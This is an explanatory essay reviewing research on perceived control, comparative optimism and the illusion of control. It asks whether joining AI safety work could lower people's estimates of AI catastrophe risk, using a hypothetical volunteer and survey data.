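# Perceived control, personal involvement and lower estimates of risk

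## What perceived control and involvement could do to a risk estimate

Perceived control is how far a person believes their own actions can change whether an event happens. Psychologists have found, mostly in studies of illness, accidents and crime, that people tend to rate a danger as less likely to strike them when they believe they can control it. Many people who work or campaign on the dangers of advanced AI give a numerical estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that they are trying to make less likely. If a sense of control lowers such estimates, joining this work might lower theirs even if the danger stayed the same. Nobody appears to have compared the same people's estimates before and after they joined, so the evidence has to come from studies of other dangers and from what people in the field report about themselves.

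Ruth, a hypothetical bookkeeper at a small hospital, goes to a public talk about AI in March and joins a local AI safety group a week later. Someone there asks how likely she thinks AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and she says 30%. She spends the summer reading papers and helping to draft a letter to her legislators. In November the same person repeats the question word for word, and she says 20%.

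Her estimate may have fallen because she learned something. Perhaps the papers were more reassuring than the talk, or she had not known in March how many people already worked on the problem. Finding them is pleasant, but it is also evidence about the risk, and she could be right to lower her estimate because of it.

Alternatively, the group's work may have lowered the risk. One volunteer's evenings over a summer can't plausibly raise the chance of human survival by ten percentage points. An effect that large is more plausible for a whole movement that gets a law passed, but then people outside the movement who hear about the law should lower their risk estimates too.

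It is also possible that Ruth just feels more able to affect the outcome. In March she saw the danger as something strangers were doing to her; by November she had colleagues and a deadline. This feeling, called felt agency, can grow whether or not she can affect anything. If her risk estimate changed only because of it, the change gives us no information about AI.

The most mundane explanation is that 30% was unusually high for Ruth. People probably join when they are most alarmed, and an estimate taken at a peak will tend to fall whatever the person does next. A single evening can raise an estimate. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a talk by Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 people who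 answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, the average rise was 12 points. Some of that may be politeness towards the speaker (the researchers raise social pressure as a possibility), and two polls on one evening can't show how much of the rise remained a month later. If Ruth gave her 30% soon after such a talk, part of her later drop may be the talk's effect fading.

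### Control, efficacy and involvement

Much perceived control is accurate, as when a driver thinks that slowing down on ice makes a crash less likely. People also perceive different amounts of control over different parts of the same danger. In *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, a study of more than 8,600 people's views of COVID-19, participants thought they had a fair amount of control over whether they caught the virus and little or none over how ill it would make them. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, describe several ways to study perceived control. Researchers can compare events that other people have rated as more or less controllable, ask each participant to rate the event, use a general personality questionnaire about control, or run an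 experiment that changes how much control people have.

Psychologists call it an illusion of control when people expect more success, or believe they have more influence, than the real link between their actions and the outcome warrants. Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017), in *What is unrealistic optimism?*, give the example of casino players who think their chances are better when they roll the dice themselves, and who bet more money when they do.

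An efficacy belief is the belief that one's own action, or one's group's action, can bring about a result. Tenants who expect a joint letter to get the lift repaired hold an efficacy belief about their group, even if each thinks their own signature makes no difference. Ruth could likewise be confident in her group without overestimating what she contributes in her evenings.

Personal involvement means taking part in an activity that bears on the outcome, by choosing, acting, working or campaigning. The tenant who carries the letter from door to door is involved. Perceived control and efficacy are beliefs, and they don't always accompany involvement. Some people campaign for years and expect to lose. So a difference between those who join and those who don't is not evidence about perceived control unless someone has also measured that belief.

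Optimistic bias is the tendency of a group's members to rate their own chance of a bad event below the average person's. *Optimistic Bias*, a short reference entry, credits the first demonstration to the psychologist Neil Weinstein, who reported in 1980 that most of the college students he asked thought themselves less likely than other students to divorce or develop a drinking problem. Researchers also call it unrealistic optimism or comparative optimism. In *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism*, Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues (2002) reasonably prefer "comparative optimism", because "bias" and "unrealistic" suggest that people misjudge their own risk, when they may be judging it well and overrating everyone else's.

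### Too low compared with what?

Suppose a medical risk calculator gives a woman a 10% chance of breast cancer, but she puts her own chance at 20% and the average woman's at 30%. She looks optimistic compared with other women, even though her estimate is twice the calculator's. These numbers are made up, but Jefferson and colleagues use the same kind of case to show that the two types of error need not occur together. Absolute optimism means estimating a risk as lower than it is. Comparative optimism means estimating one's own risk as lower than other people's, which may not be a mistake for an individual, because some people do have a lower risk than average. In *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, Shepperd, Klein and colleagues (2013) further divide the research by whether a study examines individuals or only a group.

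Most of the research is comparative, and it uses one of two measures. In the direct method, participants answer a single question. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, describe the usual form, which asks students how likely they are to get heart disease compared with the average student of their age and sex. The students circle a number from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely), with zero meaning equally likely. The reasoning is that individual risks, averaged over the whole population, must equal the average risk, so if the mean answer is below zero, at least one person must be too optimistic, although the mean doesn't show who. Harris and colleagues dispute this inference because accurate answers on so short a scale can average below zero.

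With the indirect method the participant gives two separate estimates, one for themselves and one for the average person, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The researcher then subtracts:

$$\text{comparative optimism} = \text{estimate for the average person} - \text{estimate for oneself}$$

A positive result counts as optimism. The woman above scores 30 − 20 = 10, and so would a woman who answered 15 and 5. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd want the two estimates reported separately because a change in the score could come from either one. The direct question is worse in this respect because it never collects the two estimates. There is also some evidence that the direct question produces more apparent optimism, as do scales with fewer options. In the few studies that checked answers against people's actual risk, the gap seemed to come more from overestimating other people's risk than from underestimating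 one's own.

### A danger that strikes everyone or no one

All of this assumes that one person's risk can differ from another's, as it can for a car crash. Human extinction is a shared risk, one that strikes everyone or no one, so nobody's chance differs from the average. Harris and colleagues point out that people with nothing to set themselves apart should circle zero on the comparison scale. For extinction, everyone should therefore circle zero. The subtraction also gives zero for anyone who answers consistently, so optimistic bias, as psychologists usually measure it, can't occur.

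Ruth's 20% estimate therefore does not show comparative optimism. It may be too low compared with the actual risk, but in this case there is no calculator to check it with.

The belief "I can do something about this" might justify a large reduction in someone's estimate of their risk of a car crash, but only a minute one in their estimate of the risk of extinction. A non-smoker is right to put their risk of lung cancer below the average, because the average includes smokers and the non-smoker gets the whole benefit of not smoking. When Ruth writes to her legislators, any benefit is spread over everyone alive, and its size depends on how much one more letter can do. People may carry a habit of judgment formed on icy roads over to dangers where it doesn't fit, but studies of personal risks can't establish that by themselves.

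### Distress is not probability

Ruth might also have slept better in November and still given an estimate of 30%. People can become less distressed about an outcome without thinking it less likely, so a study showing that activists are calmer doesn't show that they think the danger is smaller.

Fear and risk estimates influence each other. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd conclude from their review that anxious people tend to give higher estimates of their own risk. They describe an experiment, which Shepperd published with K. M. Taylor in 1998, on students who believed they were being tested for an enzyme deficiency. When the students thought the result was weeks away, they generally rated themselves less likely than the average student to test positive. Then the experimenters told them the result would come in a few moments, and those who had heard that the condition was serious now rated their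 chance the same as the average student's. They had learned nothing new about the risk itself, and the timing had no effect once the researchers controlled for anxiety. So fear can raise an estimate. If joining a group makes Ruth less afraid, her estimate might fall even if she thinks she has no more control than before. That is an extrapolation, since the experiment made people more anxious, not less. The causation can also run the other way, because believing that one is safe is calming.

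Someone who says "20%" at a group meeting might be reporting a belief, or might be expressing hope, something closer to "we can do this". Jefferson and colleagues consider whether optimistic answers in general are expressions of hope, and mostly reject the idea because people defend such answers and stake money on them, as they would with beliefs. It is less clear how this argument applies to an estimate the speaker may never have to act on.

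Concern about a risk is also different from an estimate of its probability. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, 93% of the audience agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although their probability estimates varied widely, with a median of about even odds. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey, AI researchers rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved. The paper acknowledges that a high rating could mean that a scenario would be disastrous, likely, or both.

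### What a catastrophe estimate is

A catastrophe estimate, often called P(doom) in the field, is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. The published figures cover nearly the whole range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Those two surely disagree, but it is often hard to tell whether people with less extreme figures do, because they are answering different questions.

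One reason risk estimates vary is that they refer to different outcomes. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists several estimates by Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI being built, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same period. Any of the three could be reported as his P(doom). Someone who recorded the 46% one year and the 20% the next would show a fall of 26 percentage points, even though Christiano had not changed his mind.

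Risk estimates also differ in their time spans and assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two researchers' estimates. Geoffrey Irving puts the risk of extinction at about 50% and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The figures alone don't show which of the two is more worried about the future he actually expects.

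Small changes of wording can matter even when the outcome sounds the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave different researchers different versions of an extinction question:

| What the question asked about | Number answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
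| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction, so the estimates in the second row should not be higher than those in the first, but they are, and the median is double. Answers within each group varied enormously, so the difference doesn't prove that the word "control" frightens people, but it is a reason not to compare figures across the rows. The format of the answer can change estimates far more. The same survey cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw example odds of rare events gave much lower estimates. Forecasts of dates also depend on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence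 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median dates moved by more than 69 years when a survey asked about the automation of labor instead of about machines able to do most human professions.

Ruth heard the same words twice, which removes most of these problems, but the answer scale could still misrepresent her change from 30% to 20%. Kestin and Soares offered their audience seven ranges, and 30% is in the middle of the 20–40% range while 20% is on its lower edge. She could tick the same range again, which would record no change, or the next one down, which would record a drop of 17.5 points because the researchers scored each range at its midpoint.

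They also asked the first question in the table with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Under the original question, Ruth's estimate should include whatever she expects laws, campaigns and her own group to achieve, so a successful summer is a legitimate reason to lower it. The added instruction requires her to ignore outside restraints on the companies, so a law that her group helped to pass should not change her answer.

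## Questionnaire studies of controllable and uncontrollable events

Most of the evidence on control and risk estimates comes from questionnaires that list misfortunes and ask people how likely each one is to happen to them. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. The good events included owning a home and living past 80, and the bad ones included lung cancer and a heart attack before 40. Overall, the students rated their chances above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones. A separate group rated how controllable each event was. As Weinstein had predicted, controllability affected the amount of optimism, though the pattern differed between good and bad events.

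Weinstein (1982), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems*, asked 100 students about 45 threats to health or life. For 34 of the threats, the students rated their own chances of being affected significantly below their peers'. They tended to be more optimistic about problems that seemed controllable, problems they had never experienced, and problems they believed appear in childhood. The last belief is often a sensible reason for confidence, because someone who has reached twenty without a childhood illness has probably escaped it.

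Controllable events differ from uncontrollable ones in other ways. In a 1993 study by Quadrel, Fischhoff and Davis, the controllable events included alcohol dependence and injury in a car accident, and the uncontrollable ones included illness from air pollution or pesticides. These events aren't equally common or serious, and either difference could affect people's answers. For that reason, Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd exclude studies of this design from their analysis of control.

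Driving allows a cleaner comparison, because a person can be in the same car with or without control of it. In 1993 the psychologist Frank McKenna compared people's estimates of their accident risk as drivers and as passengers. He also compared accidents that drivers have little control over, such as those after a tyre blowout, with accidents they have a good deal of control over, such as those on a sharp bend. People want to avoid a crash whether or not they are driving, so if optimism were only wishful thinking, it should be equally strong in both seats. If it depends on control, it should be stronger when they are driving. In a thesis on driving, Doğan made the driver and passenger comparison with 307 drivers. Their estimates differed between the two seats, which Doğan takes as evidence of an illusion of control.

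I would be slower to call it an illusion.

People usually know much more about their own driving than about their friends' driving. A cautious driver really is safer driving than riding with somebody else, so a lower estimate of risk at the wheel can be accurate. The same difficulty affects *Optimum bias and traffic accident risk perception*, in which drivers were more optimistic about the kinds of accident they thought controllable. The paper concludes that people persistently overestimate their control. But optimism also increased with driving experience, and experienced drivers may well have more control than beginners.

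Studies of COVID-19 could compare more and less controllable risks of a single disease. In *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, participants were most optimistic about not infecting others. Their optimism scores were about 10 points lower for catching the virus themselves, and about 5 points lower again for developing severe symptoms. The paper suggests perceived control as one explanation, since there was no known cure and the severity of an infection depended mostly on a person's immune system. Embarrassment might also explain part of the pattern, because admitting that one is likely to infect others is close to admitting carelessness. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* also found more optimism about infection than about severity. Its participants were still somewhat optimistic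 about severity, even though they thought they had little or no control over it, so people can evidently be optimistic without feeling in control.

Menon, Kyung and Agrawal (2009) found that people tended to think they were better off than others in areas of life they considered highly controllable (comparative optimism) and worse off in areas they considered less controllable (comparative pessimism). Both tendencies were weaker when the other person seemed more similar to the participant. Perhaps people assume that someone like them takes the same precautions they do. Participants were also willing to work harder when they felt more optimistic about something controllable.

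The answers behind that last result may not reflect what people really expect. Simmons and Massey (2012) point out that people may forecast a controllable event optimistically to set themselves a goal. A student who says she will finish her essay by Friday may be trying to make herself finish it, while privately expecting to need the weekend. Setting such a goal would be pointless for an uncontrollable event such as an earthquake. People could therefore give more optimistic answers about controllable events even if their real expectations were no more optimistic.

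### How strong is the relationship?

*Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002) is a meta-analysis of 27 independent samples. Greater perceived control was associated with greater optimistic bias. The strength of the relationship varied with participants' nationality, student status and risk status, and with the type of measure, so the pooled figure cannot be assumed to apply unchanged to a new group of people.

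Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd report a correlation of .49, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the meta-analysis, dated 2000, which covered 21 studies. It should not be quoted as the result for the 27 samples. (The two versions may overlap more than the numbers suggest, because one study can contribute several samples.)

A correlation of 0 would mean that perceived control and optimism had no linear relationship, and 1 would mean a perfect positive one. Squaring .49 gives .24, so perceived control accounted for about 24% of the variance in optimistic bias in those 21 studies. That is a large effect for this kind of research, but other factors and measurement error account for the remaining three quarters or so. The figure doesn't mean that a sense of control lowers anyone's risk estimate by 24%, or show that control causes the optimism.

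### Own risk or other people's?

Comparative optimism can increase because people lower their estimate of their own risk or because they raise their estimate of other people's. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd expect control mainly to lower people's estimates of their own risk. They reason that people think they are more likely than others to take the precautions that a controllable danger allows. A woman who believes she has a great deal of control over whether she gets HIV will think of what she does to avoid it, and may not assume that other women do the same. The reviewers also cite evidence that people prefer a controllable risk to a less dangerous uncontrollable one because they think they are better than others at controlling it.

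To check this, the reviewers looked for studies that collected separate estimates for oneself and for others and measured each person's sense of control. They found six, but three had not reported the necessary results, and the reviewers could not reach the researchers to get them. Two of the other three reported correlations, covering four samples. A negative correlation means that people who perceived more control gave lower estimates of risk.

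| Sample | Danger | Correlation with own risk | Correlation with others' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 heterosexual people at low risk | HIV | −.14 | −.10 (not significant) |
| 147 gay men at high risk | HIV | −.28 | −.29 |
| 493 heterosexual people at high risk | HIV | −.24 | −.10 |
| 84 Dutch secondary school students | Five events, including cancer and suicide | −.33 | .05 (not significant) |

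In the third study, 535 visitors to a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases answered questions about HIV. Perceived control made a difference of about half a point to their ratings of their own risk and less than a fifth of a point to their ratings of other people's risk.

This evidence is thin, and most of it concerns HIV. Perceived control accounted for between 2% and 11% of the variance in people's estimates of their own risk. Among the gay men, it was related just as strongly to estimates of other men's risk, which makes sense if they thought anyone could control HIV by taking precautions. In a later analysis of seven samples, with 1,436 people, controllability was associated more strongly with estimates of one's own risk than with estimates of the average person's, which supports the review's conclusion.

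Helweg-Larsen's *Overview of Moderators*, a summary of her own research, describes a 2011 study of college students in which men were more optimistic than women about having a happy marriage and avoiding divorce. Differences in perceived control partly accounted for the difference in their estimates of their own chances.

Bad experiences also seem to change people's estimates of their own risk more than their estimates of others'. Burger and Palmer questioned students at a university near the epicentre of a California earthquake three days after it struck. The experience had reduced the students' optimism about avoiding serious injury in a natural disaster by raising their estimates of their own risk. In one of the HIV studies, people who had previously had a sexually transmitted disease gave higher estimates of their own risk, but not of other people's. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd suggest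 that a bad experience may weaken someone's sense of control, make the event easier to imagine, or teach the person that such things happen. When they wrote, nobody had tested which explanation was right.

### How accurate answers can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011) argue in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* that the usual method can make a group look optimistic even when nobody in it is biased. Their argument is easiest to follow using the example of people who know their own future.

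About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Suppose the people who will get it know this, and circle +3 on the scale from −3 to +3 because their chance is far above the average person's. The other 94% know that they won't get it. Their chance is zero, which is only a little below the average of 6%, so they circle −1. The mean answer is:

$$0.06 \times 3 + 0.94 \times (-1) = -0.76$$

A researcher would normally read these answers as optimism, although everyone has answered sensibly. The answers would average zero only if the people who will get cancer circled a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, but the scale stops at +3. Harris and Hahn call this scale attenuation.

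Small samples make the problem worse. If a sample of 100 includes five future patients instead of six, the mean falls to −0.80. A random sample is more likely to include too few members of a rare group than too many. In a class of 25, there is about a one in five chance that nobody will get lung cancer, in which case everybody can correctly circle −1.

Real people don't know their future, but many know something that sets them apart from the average, such as a family history of a disease. Harris and Hahn show that weaker forms of the same distortions appear when people use such information sensibly.

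Another distortion, which they call base rate regression, can occur even with a fine scale and a large sample. People guess imperfectly how common an event is, and when it is rare, there is more room to guess too high than too low, so the average guess tends to be too high. Suppose everyone believes that a disease affects 12% of people when it really affects 6%, and that 80% of those who will get it have a family history of it, compared with 20% of those who won't. If people combine the 12% correctly with their family history, those with a history will estimate their own risk at about 35% and those without at about 3%. But because the disease is rarer than they think, fewer of them have a family history than their beliefs would imply, so their estimates of their own risk average about 10.8% rather than 12%.

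These people look optimistic because their average estimate of their own risk is 10.8%, less than the 12% they give for the average person. But 10.8% is nearly double their real average risk. Asking for two separate estimates and subtracting them therefore doesn't remove the problem.

Helweg-Larsen describes the same combination in a 2012 survey of 813 people with poorly controlled high blood pressure. They thought they were less likely than similar people to have a heart attack, but they also estimated their own risk as higher than the researchers calculated it to be. Base rate regression could produce this result, though the survey doesn't show that it did.

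### Why control would matter to unbiased people

These distortions can arise only if people have some information that distinguishes them from the average. Harris and colleagues point out that people have such information about controllable dangers, because they know which precautions they take.

Imagine two diseases that each affect 6% of people. One strikes entirely at random, so everyone circles zero and the mean is zero. The other depends on smoking. A fifth of people smoke and have a 26% chance of getting it, and everyone else has a 1% chance, which gives the same average of 6%. If the smokers circle +3 and the non-smokers circle −1, the mean is:

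$$0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.2$$

The group now looks slightly optimistic about the controllable disease and unbiased about the random one. A researcher who asked about many such diseases would find that controllability predicts optimism, even though nobody overestimated their control. The subtraction method would give the right answer here, because the smokers are 20 points above the average and the non-smokers, who are four times as numerous, are 5 points below it, so the differences average to zero. It would give a wrong answer if people also misjudged how common the disease was.

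A correlation between perceived control and comparative optimism is weak evidence of bias, because one would expect some correlation even if perceived control didn't make people overconfident. It may still do so.

### Testing rare good fortune

Researchers can use rare good events to distinguish optimism from the statistical distortions. Optimistic people should think they are more likely than average to experience such an event. The distortions should instead produce answers a little below zero, because most people will not experience it.

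Harris and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 102 female undergraduates at Cardiff University. For each of 40 events, the women compared their chances with those of the average female student in their year. They answered on a scale from −5 to +5, which leaves more room for extreme answers than the usual scale. The researchers took or adapted most of the events from Weinstein's 1980 list and made some of the good ones rarer. The women also rated how desirable and how controllable each event was, and estimated how many students out of 100 would experience it.

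The mean answer for the 21 bad events was −0.32, which reproduces the standard finding. For the 19 good events it was −0.46, so the women also thought they were less likely than average to get the things they wanted. Some of the individual events show how much depended on rarity:

| Event | Expected number out of 100 students | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting salary above £20,000 | 53 | +0.40 |
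| Starting salary above £30,000 | 26 | −0.84 |
| Starting salary above £40,000 | 13 | −1.38 |
| Injury in a road accident | 27 | +0.41 |
| Lung cancer | 13 | −1.21 |
| AIDS | 3 | −1.75 |

Wishful thinking does not easily explain the salary results, since more money is presumably more welcome. The lowest mean, −1.84, was for marrying a film star, which the women rated as slightly undesirable and expected about one student in 100 to do. They were significantly pessimistic about being injured in a road accident, although other researchers have found optimism among drivers.

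The researchers then used regression, a method for estimating how well several factors together predict an outcome, to see why some events received higher answers than others. Perceived frequency accounted for 58.4% of the variance between events. Controllability added another 6%, and desirability alone added nothing. The combination of controllability and desirability added 4%, but this effect would also be expected in unbiased people, because they use control to bring about good events and avoid bad ones.

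The 6% is uncertain because the effect of controllability narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = .063) when the researchers analyzed frequency, desirability and controllability together. With only 40 events, a real effect could easily have missed that standard. The percentages describe differences between events after averaging over all the women. They don't show how much one woman's estimate would change if she came to feel more in control.

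In a follow-up, 84 students judged seven common bad events and, on average, rated themselves more likely than others to experience them. *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* (Kruger and Burrus, 2004) had already reported this pessimism about common misfortunes. People in that study were also pessimistic about rare good events, but optimistic about rare misfortunes and common good events.

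### Thinking mostly about oneself

Rarity could also affect the answers for a psychological reason. Chambers, Windschitl and Suls suggest in *Egocentrism, Event Frequency, and Comparative Optimism* that people think mostly about themselves when they compare their chances with other people's. Someone who knows she is unlikely to be falsely accused of a serious crime may say she is less likely than average to be accused, forgetting that the average person is unlikely to be accused too.

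In 2003, Chambers and colleagues varied how likely the same event was by changing the period in which it could happen. Fifty-two students compared their chances of experiencing 16 events with other students' chances, over either a short or a long period, such as buying their dream home within 6 years or within 32 years. A longer period makes the purchase more likely for everyone, so it gives no obvious reason to think one's chances have improved relative to other students'. Yet on a scale from −4 to +4, where positive numbers meant more likely than other students, the average answer was 0.66 for long periods and −0.64 for short ones. A separate group of 20 students felt slightly more in control over the long periods, but the difference was not significant, and Chambers and colleagues think it was too small to explain the result.

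The students also gave higher answers for desirable events (0.69) than for undesirable ones (−0.67). This looks like evidence for wishful thinking, although the regression by Harris and colleagues found no such effect. Control may explain some of the difference, because the separate group rated the desirable events as more controllable.

Chambers and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by Klar and others, in which people rated even a randomly selected person as less likely than that person's peers to suffer a misfortune. This belief probably wouldn't comfort anyone, so a better explanation is that the raters neglected the peers' chances.

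Harris and colleagues accept that people may think this way, but they doubt that these studies show an error. Most people who take an effective precaution really are at less risk than the average person, just as most people have more than the average number of legs because the few who have lost one bring the average slightly below two. To prove that people are too self-centred, researchers would have to show that they give others less weight than an accurate estimate would.

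### Beds, dice and counters

In four more studies, Harris and colleagues gave participants the information they needed to work out the odds. In Study 2, students looked at grids of black and white squares that represented hospital beds. The black beds carried an often fatal virus. About half the students estimated their own chance of getting an infected bed, and the rest estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. Both groups saw the same three grids, in which 5%, 52% or 95% of the squares were black. The researchers analysed answers from 95 students, who gave slightly higher estimates for themselves than for Sarah. This is the opposite of optimism, but the difference was not reliable.

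Study 3 recruited 389 people in the United States online. Some imagined losing $100 if a die came up six at least twice in four throws, or a container of poison landing where it would contaminate a city's water. Others considered harmless versions of the same events. People judged an event more likely when its outcome was bad than when it was harmless, but whether they or someone else would suffer made no reliable difference.

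In Studies 4 and 5, some participants stood to lose £5 of real money if they drew a red counter at least once in four draws from a bag of six counters, replacing the counter each time. They estimated their own chance of doing so, while others estimated the chance for another player or for a game with no money at stake. The true chance is about 52%. In Study 4, the average estimate was 46% with money at stake and 37% without, whoever was playing. However, answers to a follow-up question suggested that the researchers had not made the difference between playing and watching clear enough. In Study 5, the researchers put the £5 note in an envelope with written instructions saying that it now belonged to the participant. With money at stake, people then gave higher estimates for themselves than for another player.

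These results are good evidence against a general tendency to believe what one wants to be true. They are weaker evidence about control, because nobody can choose an uninfected bed by being careful or steer a falling container. People who are optimistic only when they feel in control would show no optimism in these cases.

For the counters, people who estimated their own chances were no more confident than people who estimated somebody else's. This is harder to explain if control matters, because the first group expected to draw the counters themselves, and experiments on the illusion of control suggest that taking part in a game of chance can make people feel they influence it.

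### The reply from defenders of the bias

Shepperd and colleagues, who include Weinstein, had replied to the statistical criticism in 2013. They argued that it applies mainly to studies that compare a whole group with the average, and that even in those studies the problems are much less serious than they seem. Harris and colleagues agree that the criticism applies mainly to such studies, but point out that most research on optimism makes this comparison. They also think their regression shows that the problems are serious, because desirability explained nothing once they had allowed for frequency.

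A defender can fairly object that judging a grid of squares is very different from judging one's risk of a heart attack. Participants in the experiments receive all the relevant information at once, but in ordinary life people have to look for it, and someone who wants reassurance may stop looking as soon as she finds some. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that people may search in a biased way, but they did not design their experiments to test this.

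The correlations between perceived control and people's estimates of their own risk avoid the problem of the short comparison scale, but they don't show that the estimates are too low. A man who always uses condoms has good reason to say that he has a lot of control over whether he catches HIV and that his risk is low. To find out whether feeling in control has made him underestimate his risk, researchers would need to know his actual risk, or to change how much control he feels without changing that risk.

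## Experiments on the illusion of control in games of chance

Researchers can change how much control people feel they have in a lottery, without changing their chances of winning, by letting some people pick a ticket and giving the others one. If the people who picked are more confident of winning, their confidence can't come from better precautions or private knowledge about themselves, as a driver's confidence might.

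Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, argued that people become overconfident in games of chance when the games resemble tasks that need skill. In a skilled task, it helps to choose one's materials, be familiar with them, get involved and have a weak competitor. None of this helps in a lottery, but Langer predicted that it would still make people more confident. She defined the illusion of control only as an inflated expectation of success, so a person could have it without feeling any influence over the result.

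Langer's first experiment tested the effect of competition. Thirty-six men bet up to 25 cents a round on drawing a higher card than an opponent who was secretly working for her. Men who faced a shy opponent with a nervous twitch and a sport coat that was too small bet more than men who faced a confident, well-dressed one. *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments* (Presson, 1997) recounts that Langer also found people were less willing to swap a lottery ticket when it carried familiar letters instead of strange symbols.

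### Tickets and involvement

The best-known experiment is Langer's Study 2, which Clark and Wohl (2021) describe in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*. Langer sold office workers $1 lottery tickets that carried pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own ticket, and the experimenter handed tickets to another 26, each matched to someone who had chosen. Just before the draw, Langer asked everyone how much they would sell their ticket back for. Those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, about 4.4 times the $1.96 that the others asked for. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, add that the choosers were twice as likely to refuse to sell.

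In Study 6, Langer varied people's involvement in a lottery without letting anyone choose their original ticket. Some participants learned all three of their lottery numbers on the day they bought the ticket. Others learned them over successive days, which presumably kept the lottery on their minds but gave them no influence over it. On the day of the draw, Langer offered everyone a ticket in a different lottery with an obviously better chance of winning. Of those who had learned their numbers over successive days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. They were also more confident that their ticket would win.

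This is stronger evidence than the ticket prices, because turning down better odds is a real mistake and a confidence rating at least concerns winning. But these participants only waited, so their involvement was passive. Langer reported similar effects for active involvement and for practice. Later researchers have mostly studied involvement by having people throw dice or a ball themselves, which is very different from carrying a half-revealed ticket around for several days.

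### Expected success, felt influence and bets

Langer never asked her participants how much control they thought they had. As Presson points out, she also compared groups with each other rather than with the actual odds. Suppose the true chance of winning is 20%, and one group estimates it at 20% and the other at 10%. The first group would show an illusion of control by Langer's method, even though its estimate is correct and the second group's is too low.

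In 1979, Benassi, Sweeney and Drevno told students to concentrate their mental energy on making a chosen color land face up on a die, and asked them to rate their control over the result. Conditions designed to induce an illusion of control raised the students' confidence and, to a lesser extent, their ratings of their own control. Presson and Benassi found the same pattern in a 1996 meta-analysis. Experiments that measured perceived control directly produced smaller effects, on average, than experiments that inferred it from indirect measures such as predictions of future success or willingness to trade tickets.

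Langer's theory can explain this, because a direct question about control may remind people that they are playing a game of chance. A simpler explanation is that many people who bet more or predict more wins never felt any control. It is hard to tell which is right, because researchers can only find out whether people feel in control by asking them.

*Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), a later meta-analysis by Stefan and David, gives a fairly large pooled effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the illusion condition would score higher than about 73% of the comparison group. But Stefan and David warn that the experiments measured such different things that they may not all concern the same phenomenon. Any pooled figure for published experiments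 will also be too high if journals preferred positive results.

Presson tested whether the usual measures correlate by giving three tasks to the same 91 women. They predicted coin flips, tried to influence a die mentally, and judged how much pressing a key controlled a light. Women who felt more control over the die also thought they had done better at it (correlation .40) and predicted more success with coins (.21). But how much they overestimated the link between the key and the light was almost unrelated to their other answers, with correlations between .04 and .08. So a person can be overconfident about a coin without overestimating the effect of pressing a key. To find out whether Ruth, the bookkeeper who joined an AI safety group, has an illusion of control, one would have to ask her separately about her influence and about the chance of catastrophe.

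### Does choosing make people expect to win?

Langer's results were difficult to replicate. In the years after her paper, Robert Ladouceur and his colleagues in Quebec struggled to reproduce her effects on confidence and betting with coins and dice. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried to replicate the effect of choosing a ticket in four experiments and failed each time. They also found no replication of Langer's Study 2 in research on social psychology and decisions.

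The largest challenge came from Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* They first proposed other reasons for Langer's ticket prices. People who chose a ticket could pick a football player they liked, and may have wanted to keep the card. They may also have expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had picked and it then won. Neither reason requires people to think their ticket is more likely to win. This explanation of the prices seems right to me, because if people had been pricing only their chance of winning, the choosers would have had to think that chance was more than four times as high as the others did.

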